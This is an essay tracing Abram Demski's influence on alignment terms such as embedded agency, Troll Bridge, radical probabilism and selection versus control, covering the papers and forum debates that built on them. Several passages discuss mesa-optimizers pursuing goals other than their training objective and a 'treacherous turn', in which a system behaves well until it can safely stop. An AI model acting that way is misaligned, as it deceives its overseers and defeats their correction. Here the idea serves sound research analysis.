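# Abram Demski's Influence on AI Alignment Terms and Arguments

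## Demski's terms and how their influence can be traced

Abram Demski is an AI safety researcher who works on agent foundations, the attempt to define precisely what it means for a system to hold beliefs, pursue goals and make choices. He did his best-known work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, and published much of it on the discussion site LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as independent in its profile *Abram Demski* and says he has recently worked on when people can justifiably trust an AI. In 2025 he ran a project on that question with four mentees, as he reports in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, and two of them became co-authors of his paper *Understanding Trust*.

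Demski coined several phrases used in alignment writing, and he introduced readers to several more that others had coined. People confuse the two groups. At least one LessWrong reader thought Demski had coined "myopia" because the word was in the titles of his posts, but the term was Evan Hubinger's.

### Embedded agency

The phrase most closely tied to Demski's name is embedded agency, meaning agency in a system that is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same parts. Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then also at MIRI, published their joint series of posts on it in autumn 2018. According to MIRI's page *Embedded Agency*, the paper version followed in early 2019, and all versions were substantially updated in August 2020. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* credits Demski with the new content.

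Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the idea in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

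Emmy is part of the world she is reasoning about, so her own decision is one of the facts about that world. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She can't store even one fully detailed hypothesis about the world, because it is bigger than she is. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can change herself, for better or worse.

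Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. For the mathematics of such an agent they turn to AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI picks its action at step $k$ by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program, and the last sum runs over every program that would print exactly these observations $o$ and rewards $r$ if the universal computer $U$ ran it on the agent's actions. Each such program is a possible description of how the world works. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. For each possible action, AIXI multiplies these weights by the total reward from now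 until the last step $m$ and adds up the results over everything it might observe, assuming that it will also choose well at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest total.

AIXI is uncomputable, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why this causes a problem when the environment contains another AIXI. AIXI is the optimal Bayesian agent for "lower semicomputable" environments, roughly those whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable, so an environment that contains another AIXI may not be either. If it isn't, the true environment is missing from the set the agent considers, and any theorem that assumes the true environment is in that set no longer applies.

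According to Demski and Garrabrant, an embedded agent differs from AIXI in four ways. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts resemble the environment's parts. These features are related. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case its input and output channels are not well defined. Still, the four features suggest dividing the subject into four subproblems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

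In decision theory, an agent usually takes the action with the highest score, which requires a function from actions to scores. Emmy has no such function. If she already knows that she won't take some action, its probability is zero, and when she tries to compute what would follow from it, she divides zero by zero. Using proofs instead also fails, as the five-and-ten problem shows. An agent may take \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it can prove that the five pays more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent could prove the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", it would take the five. That would make the first half true, and the second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence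 would make the sentence true, and the agent can prove *that*. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds its proof and takes the \$5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and giving the agent more time to think does not prevent it.

Embedded world-models concern how an agent can reason with a model that has to fit inside the world it describes. Standard Bayesian learning starts with a full list of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. An agent too small to hold the true world on its list loses many of the method's guarantees. Another problem is what the agent should do when it discovers that it stated its goal in terms of things that don't exist.

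Robust delegation is about an agent that builds a successor more intelligent than itself. The first agent needs some assurance that the successor won't use that intelligence against it. The successor has to work out and respect the goals of a creator that is slower, easily manipulated and possibly confused about what the world contains.

Subsystem alignment concerns the same problem inside a single agent. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself that only wants to make money, and that part may propose plans that look profitable but are ruinous. Such a subsystem can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich enough space finds a solution that is itself searching for something. For this case, the *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* adopts the vocabulary of Evan Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*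 (2019). The original search process, such as the training of a neural network, is the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that the base optimizer produces, whether or not the programmers wanted one. Its goal need only have been useful for the base objective in the cases that training covered, so the two may differ in other cases. Inner alignment is the problem of making them match. Garrabrant is an author of both works, so the shared vocabulary is poor evidence that an idea spread from one group of people to another.

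Demski and Garrabrant do not solve any of these problems, and they describe their paper as an informal survey of obstacles. In the full-text version, they say they are mostly not trying to link each research problem directly to a particular way an AI could fail. They worry more generally that people will build powerful optimizers while still confused about what an agent is. The paper's influence is harder to trace because it has no central theorem to cite, so anyone who wants to build on it formally has to supply the theorem.

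### Who coined what

| Term | Date | Meaning | Originator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | 2018 | Agency in a system that is part of the world it acts on | Demski and Garrabrant, jointly |
| Selection versus control | 2019 | Optimising by trying and scoring many options, as against steering along one path with no retry | Demski |
| Partial agency | 2019 | Optimising through some channels of influence while ignoring others | Demski |
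| Predict-O-Matic | 2019 | A fictional prediction machine that influences what it predicts | Demski |
| Myopia | 2019 | Optimising only the present answer or episode | Hubinger |
| Mesa-optimizer; inner alignment | 2019 | A trained model that itself optimises; the problem of making its goal match the training objective | Hubinger and colleagues |
| Troll Bridge | 2019 (Demski's post) | A decision problem in which a proof-based agent refuses a safe action | Sam Eisenstat (results); Tsvi (story, tentatively) |
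| Radical probabilism | From the 1960s | The view that rational belief change need not begin from any certainty | Richard Jeffrey |

Most of these credits come from Demski himself. His post *Troll Bridge* (2019) credits Sam Eisenstat with all of the results and most of the informal interpretation. Demski thinks the troll story came from Tsvi (he gives only the first name), but he isn't sure. In *Partial Agency* (2019), he reports three names for one cluster of ideas: Evan's "myopia", Scott's "stop-gradients" and his own "directionality". The distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019) is his own, though he wrote the post in response to the mesa-optimizer work, whose definition of an optimizer he found too narrow. Radical probabilism is the clearest case of a borrowed term. LessWrong's page on the subject credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with inventing it.

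The word "embedded" was also in use before Demski wrote about embedded agency. LessWrong's topic page *Embedded Agency* lists a 2014 post by Nate Soares, also of MIRI, on Botworld, a toy universe for studying self-modifying agents "embedded in their environment". Four years later, Demski and Garrabrant gave the whole subject a name and argued that its problems belong together.

### Four grades of evidence

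The weakest kind of evidence for influence is the appearance of one of Demski's words, which shows very little because the words have other uses. The same LessWrong page lists a 2026 post on building "semantic spaces", which is about embeddings in the language-processing sense, and another on whether mortality is "structurally embedded in life". "Control" is even weaker evidence, since "AI control" is now the name of a safety strategy unrelated to Demski's distinction.

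A passing citation is better evidence of influence, because it shows at least that the writer knew of the source. MIRI's fundraising posts for 2018 and 2019 both link to the full text of *Embedded Agency*, which is unsurprising because MIRI employed both authors. The fundraising appeals don't depend on whether the problems the paper describes for Emmy are real.

In the third grade, somebody builds a definition, theorem or argument on the idea, and a fair test is whether the new work would hold up without it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an embedded agent as an algorithm that its environment simulates, so every step of the agent's computation is a change in the state of the world. It then describes the agent's capabilities by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its input-output behaviour, with the environment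 as the computer that runs the program. The paper does build on embedded agency, because its definition requires the agent to be part of the world. It is harder to say how much of the paper depends on Demski's work, since its tools come from Turing and Kolmogorov and the idea of an agent inside its world is older than 2018. The argument about two AIXIs also belongs in this grade, with the same reservation.

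Finally, someone may test the idea or try to rebut it, which takes more engagement than a friendly citation and counts as influence even when the critic is right. Some readers did this in the comments under the full-text version. One asked how Emmy could know her own source code perfectly, and argued that without that certainty she would have a reason to keep looking until she found that the ten pays ten. This objection partly works against an agent that relies on proofs about its own code, but Demski and Garrabrant expect a similar failure in agents that don't use proofs, so it would have to apply to those too. Another reader pointed out that a fractal contains exact copies of itself, so a part can in principle match the whole. The reply was that this works only for infinite sets, and real computers have finite memory.

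### Scores and links

Forum statistics are the easiest evidence to collect. LessWrong users vote on posts, and GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the posts and comments that link to each post. Dates in brackets are those of the page copies the figures came from.

| Post | LessWrong score | Incoming links |
|---|---|---|
| *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* | 222 (1 May 2026) | about 112 (27 June 2026) |
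| *Selection vs Control* | 180 (1 September 2025) | about 56 (27 June 2026) |
| *Troll Bridge* | 88 (1 May 2026) | about 14 (8 August 2026) |
| *Partial Agency* | 76 (17 November 2025) | about 20 (26 August 2026) |

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, the short story in which Demski introduced his prediction machine, has a higher vote score than any of them. On LessWrong's page for Demski's sequence *Partial Agency* (2019), it had 364 points on 17 November 2025 and 376 by the following August. It outscores the post *Partial Agency* by nearly five to one among LessWrong's general readership. The ratio is less than three to one among the specialists on the Alignment Forum, where the story had 91 points and the post had 34 in a copy of the sequence's page from 16 October 2025. More people will finish a story than a theoretical post, which helps explain the parable's lead.

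A post's score also reflects readers' opinion of it rather than how they used it. The opening instalment of the 2018 series had 245 points on 1 May 2026, and in the reviews under *Embedded Agents* one reader calls it the "friendliest explanation to MIRI's research agenda". The reader is praising the explanation, which doesn't show that anyone used it to prove anything about embedded agents.

Link counts look more solid, but many of the links are weak evidence of influence. Of the 56 or so links to *Selection vs Control*, nearly half come from comments and at least six more from Demski's own later posts. Two long discussions with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky count twice because somebody posted them on a second forum. MIRI's two fundraising appeals also count twice, so they supply four of the links to *Embedded Agency*. On 1 September 2025, LessWrong's topic page *Selection vs Control*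 listed only nine posts under the term. Demski wrote two of them, and David Manheim, who took up the distinction in a series on optimisation, wrote four. So a fairly small group of people did most of the work under that heading, although the 180 points may suggest otherwise.

The counts can also be too low because GreaterWrong's lists cover only forum posts and comments. They include a one-line comment with a hyperlink but omit a journal article or conference paper that builds a theorem on one of these ideas.

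## Formal theory: embedded agency, Troll Bridge and radical probabilism

Researchers were trying to embed AIXI in its own world several years before Demski and Garrabrant named the subject. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the main attempts. In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme one, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

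In 2015 researchers at MIRI gave AIXI access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even when those programs consult the same oracle. This lets AIXI consider worlds that contain other agents like itself, which the original AIXI can't do. The 2025 papers on embedded agents could draw on this older mathematics, so identifying Demski and Garrabrant's influence on them takes some care.

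### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter study what they consider the most obvious way to embed AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts its percepts (observations and rewards) and treats its actions as coming from outside the world. Their "joint AIXI" predicts actions and percepts together, as if one program had generated both. People usually assumed that this approach would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter knew of no detailed analysis of it.

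Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a very simple world, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same bit as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI does not learn this rule. The probability it gives to the percepts having copied the actions all along falls toward zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above some fixed positive number however long the sequence gets.

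Normalising AIXI's probabilities is a partial repair. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum so that they add up to one. The agent's probability for the correct next percept then tends to one in any deterministic world that AIXI considers. Wyeth and Hutter doubt the result extends to worlds with randomness, but leave the question open.

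The harmful action sequences are uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them. Joint AIXI might never produce one when it chooses its own actions. The theorem therefore removes a guarantee but does not show that the agent would behave badly.

Wyeth and Hutter use the phrase "embedded agency" in their abstract and compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, which is Alexei's situation. They give no source for the phrase or the comparison, and say only that people make the comparison frequently. It may now be familiar enough in this small field that people use it without citing a source. Their proofs rest on earlier work in algorithmic information theory and don't depend on the comparison.

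### Cooperation between copies

The debt is clearer in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group at Google that includes Hutter. The group cites Demski and Garrabrant for the shift to agents that model themselves as part of their environment. Its agents spread their beliefs over "universes", each of which describes how the agent and everything around it behave. Before each step, the agent predicts its own action as well as the next percept, and afterwards it learns from both. When it takes action $a$ after history $h$, the weight $w$ of each universe $\lambda$ changes like this:

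$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

The numerator is the probability that universe $\lambda$ assigned to the action, and the denominator is the weighted average of that probability over all universes. Universes that assigned the action a higher probability than this average gain weight. Ordinary AIXI does not make this adjustment.

If the agent meets the "grain-of-truth" condition, meaning that it gives the true universe some positive weight, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents in the universe keep learning. The condition is hard to meet. Suppose that two agents each list the policies the other might follow and then work out their own best policy. The first agent's best policy may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may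 now be missing from the first agent's list, and so on. Joint AIXI has the same problem, since its own behaviour lies outside its hypotheses. The Google group solves the problem with reflective oracles and also with a new predictor that can reason consistently about agents that use it.

The advantage of such agents is easiest to see in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, so it recommends defecting, which yields 1 more whatever the copy does. Mutual defection is also the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own move. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action.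 Under this theory, an agent that knows it faces a copy expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

The group's "embedded equilibrium" is a version of the Nash equilibrium for agents like these. An agent considering a different move uses commonly agreed probabilities for how the agents' policies depend on each other, instead of holding the other's move fixed. In the subjective version, each agent has its own beliefs about this dependence, which need only be consistent with what happens. The group proves that, in repeated games, its agents get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if they satisfy the grain-of-truth condition and don't rule out any possible history in advance.

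The copies don't even have to know that they are copies. In one of the group's examples, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each starts with probability $\alpha$ that it faces a copy and $1-\alpha$ that it faces an unrelated agent. Cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an unrelated agent, so it pays once a copy seems more likely than not. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, both begin by defecting. But copies always make the same move and unrelated agents often don't, so each round of matching moves makes a copy more likely. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, they switch to cooperating for good if

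$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the probability, under the agent's prior, that a policy would defect $k$ times in a row against a defector. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the switch comes when $m_k$ drops below 3/7, or about 0.43. If policies that defect forever hold more of the prior than that, the switch never comes and the copies go on defecting.

Cooperation therefore depends on the prior. The group argues for a high $\alpha$ because describing a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long as describing one with two different agents, and priors like AIXI's give more weight to universes with short descriptions. A prior can also do harm by leading an agent to believe that departing from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. The agent then never departs, so it never finds out that it was wrong. The group proves that for any deterministic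 policy and environment, some set of beliefs will lock the agent into that policy.

The group also treats Demski and Garrabrant's survey as a list of problems to work through. It counts its predictor as progress on embedded world-models and leaves open how an agent can safely modify itself while keeping its goals. The survey influenced the choice of problem, but the proofs don't depend on it. They draw on AIXI, reflective oracles and game theory that Kalai and Lehrer published in the 1990s. The agents are far from anything one could build, since they are uncomputable and must all consult the same oracle.

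### Agents smaller than their world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, by researchers mostly at the University of Alberta, focuses on a different feature of embedded agents, their size. The "big world hypothesis" is the idea that the world is too large for any agent to learn a final solution, so the agent should keep adapting. Researchers usually create this situation by artificially capping the agent's memory or computing power. The Alberta group cites Demski and Garrabrant as saying that standard formulations leave out embeddedness, then uses embeddedness itself to limit the agent. Its agent occupies a finite part of an environment that can run any computation. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours.

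The group proposes that such an agent should seek "interactivity":

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and in the second term the program gets the past as input. A ticking clock scores low because its future is simple with or without the past. A series of coin tosses also scores low because the past doesn't help predict it. To score high, an agent has to behave in complicated ways that its past makes predictable. The group proves that an agent's capacity limits how high it can score.

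No program can compute $K$ in general, so in their experiment the researchers compared the errors of two predictors, one frozen and one that kept learning. The agent observed only its own actions and had to keep acting in ways that the learning predictor could follow and the frozen one couldn't. Deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear step between them, kept this up by producing a slowly changing wave. Networks with the standard nonlinear step (ReLU) collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. The linear networks' interactivity rose a lot with depth but only marginally with width.

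The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favoured the linear networks. The agents also had no external environment, so the results are only weak evidence about nonlinear networks in other settings.

### Troll Bridge

The Google group's agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes a case, due to Sam Eisenstat, in which this way of deciding seems to go badly wrong, because the agent refuses a safe action whatever its prior.

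An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". In the first version, this means that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic (PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers), is inconsistent. The agent gets +10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for staying off the bridge. It looks for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get that much" and takes the action with the highest proven score.

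The argument relies on Löb's theorem, as in the five-and-ten problem. In symbols, with $\Box P$ for "PA proves $P$":

$$\text{if PA proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$, which means that if PA proves $P$, then $P$ is true, only when it can also prove $P$ itself. In particular, if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the troll will leave it alone.

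Now let $P$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves $P$, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given its code, the agent must have crossed because PA also proved that crossing pays +10, or that it pays 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
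5. So if PA proves $P$, then $P$ is true. PA can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$.

The agent finds this proof. It can also prove that staying off the bridge pays 0, so it doesn't cross.

Step 3 has a gap, as one commenter noticed. Proving two different payoffs for crossing shows only that the agent *doesn't* cross. The commenter then filled the gap for the +10 case. PA can prove that a proof of the +10 payoff exists and that the agent's code makes it cross on finding such a proof. PA therefore also proves that the agent crosses, which contradicts the proof that it doesn't.

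Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proof can't be expected to trust a bridge it hasn't proven safe. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The agent also makes the wrong decision in a second version, where it weighs probabilities and gives probability zero to anything that logic refutes. It follows a "chicken rule": if it is ever certain that it won't take an action, it takes that action. The rule is meant to block spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem. This time the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing leads to the explosion. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would turn down a likely +10. Dropping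 the chicken rule would make the spurious proofs possible again.

Experience doesn't help either. Demski says that an agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, might cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof. He leaves out the proof of this claim.

Some readers defended the agent. One put its reasoning in ordinary words: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is good, so I have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously crazy, but he argued that in chess it would be silly to reject a winning queen sacrifice on the grounds that only bad players sacrifice queens. After a long exchange, he conceded that a dumb-looking move can be a fair reason to expect more dumb moves, but not when the move looks dumb only because of the mistakes expected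 to follow it. He also shifted his argument to the probabilistic agent, which can't use the same defense because it could cross as a calculated risk, without a proof that crossing is good.

Another reader suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable. I think this answer shows only that the proposal needs a theory of when to stop, and nobody in the exchange had one.

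### Counterfactuals that match the evidence

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski nevertheless sided largely with evidential decision theory. He argued that an agent's estimate of what *would* happen if it acted should equal what it expects *given* that it acts, because otherwise someone could offer it a set of bets that it would accept and be sure to lose on. By Demski's account, Eisenstat had used Troll Bridge to argue for causal decision theory but changed his mind after hearing the betting argument.

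Troll Bridge is a problem for this view because the evidential agent is the one that fails to cross. Demski responds by keeping the two numbers equal in practice but calculating them separately. Suppose both are +10 for crossing. In step 1 of the proof, the agent imagines that it has proved crossing to be bad. That lowers what it expects *given* that it crosses, but its separate estimate of what *would* happen if it crossed can stay at +10. The agent could then have crossed for a good reason, so step 2 fails and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Without the proof, both numbers stay at +10, so they differ only in the imagined case.

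Demski had not built an agent that works this way, and he explained why doing so is hard. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a small box holds \$1, and a big box holds \$10 only if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take the big box alone. An agent that gets \$10 by taking only the big box may conclude that it would have got \$11 by taking both. It never sees the result of the choice it didn't make, so nothing corrects the mistake. Demski wanted rules strict enough to correct it but loose enough to let the agent cross the bridge. Commenters later asked whether anyone had seriously tried the mathematics, and one offered their own theory.

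The most substantial reply came from a developer of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which hypotheses can describe the world only partly. Demski had written that this theory doesn't "respect logic" in the way needed to solve Troll Bridge meaningfully. The developer asked for a specific case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for that reason. Demski couldn't give one and said he didn't want to call such an agent defective. He thought it might cross the bridge, because learning would eventually eliminate any hypothesis that failed. He objected that this wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is. That objection is rather weak for someone who only wants a safe learning algorithm, but Demski was asking about counterfactuals.

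### Radical probabilism

The same exchange turned to radical probabilism, the view Demski took from Richard Jeffrey. In standard Bayesian updating, a person learns some fact $E$ for certain and then adjusts everything else. Evidence is often less clear than that. Suppose that someone on a platform hears a muffled announcement, and that $E$ is "the next train is the express" and $A$ is "I will arrive on time". The announcement raises the probability of $E$ from 0.5 to 0.8. Jeffrey's rule gives the new probability of $A$:

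$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P(A \mid E)\,P_{\text{new}}(E) + P(A \mid \text{not } E)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not } E)$$

If the chance of arriving on time is 0.9 with the express and 0.2 without it, the probability of $A$ was 0.55 before the announcement. The announcement raises it to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 without requiring anyone to become certain of anything.

Jeffrey's rule still keeps the 0.9 and the 0.2 fixed. Demski wants to allow freer changes, and logical induction gave him a model of how they could be rational. It treats probabilities as market prices, which can move simply because the system has thought for longer. The prices count as rational if traders of a certain kind can't exploit them. Demski's everyday example is someone who sleeps on a question and wakes up with a firmer view, without being able to name anything new they learned. Demski also thinks models of human values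 should allow for this kind of change, because people revise their preferences by thinking about them.

The infra-Bayesian commenter thought existing tools could handle the idea. A radical update is equivalent to an ordinary update on hidden evidence, and an agent that is uncertain about its own computations can get such evidence from their results. Demski accepted the equivalence but preferred a theory that doesn't have to specify the hidden evidence.

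The commenter objected more sharply to the market, asking why an agent should care that imaginary traders could exploit it if nobody can make those trades in its actual environment. Demski granted that this was a weakness but defended the betting approach, saying that it keeps producing principles that look right for other reasons. He added that a formal link to practical success "would be great".

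They also disagreed about human values. The commenter found it easy to imagine having a fixed set of values and suggested that philosophical deliberation might be partly for show. To be persuaded, the commenter wanted a theory that kept all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and allowed a wider range of goals. Demski agreed that logical induction wasn't that theory, but he suspected that a broader theory would include both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism.

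## Conceptual argument: selection, control and inner alignment

Whether a trained model is a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimizer by what happens inside it, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer, though the person who searched through possible designs for it was.

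A problem for any definition based on behaviour is that every object behaves as if it were optimising something. A bottle cap, for instance, perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent goal, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

Demski responded in June 2019 with *Selection vs Control*. He argued that people use "optimizer" for two different kinds of thing, and that this definition covers only one of them.

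His main example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard optimisation algorithm. It constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, evaluates it, and repeats. After many rounds it outputs a single choice. A bad candidate wastes only computing time, because only the final output matters.

His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile also uses feedback, but each adjustment affects where it can go next, and it can't return to the launcher and try a different route.

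The difference between selection and control matters for measuring optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. On a simple version of this measure, picking the best of $2^n$ random samples counts as $n$ bits of optimisation. The measure suits selection, where the options and their scores are explicit. For a control process such as a guided missile, an observer has to decide which other paths were possible, what an unguided missile would have done, and perhaps what the missile's target was.

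Demski then goes through a series of increasingly capable systems to ask when a controller becomes an agent.

| System | How it works | Does it search through options? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No meaningful sensors or actuators | No |
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature and corrects it | No |
| Plant | Like a very complex thermostat, with no explicit target | No |
| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple model of the world and steers by formula | Probably not |
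| Chess program | Considers many moves and evaluates each one | Yes |

Only the chess program meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The missile may represent both the world and its objective, but it does not search, so it has no "goal" in their sense. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program.

The chess program is also a controller, because it has to play each game well and can't take back a move. To choose a move, it runs a selection process inside the control process. Demski calls this the best way known to build a very powerful controller. As a selector, the program is judged by how well its moves score in its own model. As a controller, it is judged by how it does in real games. If the model misjudges a type of position, the program can find the top-scoring move and still lose. Demski compares confusing these two standards to mistaking a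 map for the territory.

Selection and control can also nest in other ways. When engineers train a network in a physics simulation to control a robot, selection produces the controller. A search algorithm can also contain a controller, because it must choose which candidate to test next and each test uses up computing time.

### Definitions that fail

Demski had no formal definition of the distinction, so he tried several and looked for counterexamples.

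Perfect feedback on each option is not what distinguishes selection from control. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, gets noisy feedback, but Demski still considers it selection, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

Demski thought that feedback mattered. If evaluating an option took infinite resources, a search could no longer filter options and would have to get its one attempt right, which is control. A commenter with experience of control engineering thought this was backwards, since people search only when they can't work out the answer. If a jacuzzi is too cold, for example, nobody needs to try out heating schedules, because leaving the heater on is obviously best. Demski replied that search works best when the situation is well understood. Search is extremely useful in chess, where the rules are fully known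 and nothing is hidden.

Another possible definition of selection is that trying one option doesn't change how good the others are. The multi-armed bandit problem is a counterexample. In it, a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown but fixed odds. No pull affects the odds of later pulls, so the problem counts as selection under this definition. But Demski considers it control, because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull and can't treat any of them as a mere test.

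The definition Demski liked best compares selection to offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, and control to online algorithms, where every step does. A company can let a network perform terribly for millions of training steps, but not while it is serving customers on a live website. Evolution is a counterexample, because Demski considers it obviously a selection process, yet it looks more like an online algorithm. Some readers disagreed that evolution is selection, arguing that it can't go back to an earlier option and has no final output, which makes it look more like control.

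Finally, Demski considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing the same system. On this view, selection describes what happens inside the system, and control describes how well it performs when viewed from outside. This fits the chess program, but he ended the post "somewhat confused" about the issue.

### What a search-based definition misses

The worry for inner alignment is that a model could competently pursue the wrong outcome without doing any internal search, so someone who looked only for search would miss such a model. Demski thought it could be severely misaligned, though it wouldn't plan a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop. He added that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

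One of Hubinger's co-authors endorsed the distinction in the comments and explained why the paper had focused on search. Given a very unfamiliar input, a selector will still choose an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, and wrote that a definition based on behaviour would be better, since behaviour is what causes harm, but that Hubinger and his co-authors had not managed to find one.

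Demski answered that a controller like the missile might be fairly simple and might survive safeguards against mesa-optimizers. A limit on processing power, for example, might prevent internal search without stopping a system that steers by formula. The co-author doubted that such controllers could handle complicated tasks. A missile that had to choose its own target and evade countermeasures would probably need to search. But AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played complex video games well without any search built into their design, and the co-author didn't know whether they had learned to search internally.

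Hubinger defended the original definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that training mostly selects for behaviour, so a definition based on behaviour might be easier to use. Hubinger replied with an example in which a model learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then enters a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The model may head for the exit or for the arrow. A model that heads for the exit and one that heads for the arrow behave identically in training, so predicting which one training will produce requires some idea of which internal algorithms training favours.

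This is a good reason to study a model's internals, but it doesn't show that search is the only dangerous thing to find there. A model could also head for the arrow by following simple rules. In a similar example from critics of the definition, a small feedforward network does no explicit search but still learns to go to the nearest key in a game that rewards opening chests.

### Goodhart's law and rockets

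David Manheim was the first to build on the distinction at length, in a four-part series in summer 2019 on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become misleading once people optimise for it. Designing a rocket on a computer is selection, guiding it in flight is control, and building and testing prototypes mixes the two. Manheim added "direct solution", where engineers calculate the best answer without comparing candidates.

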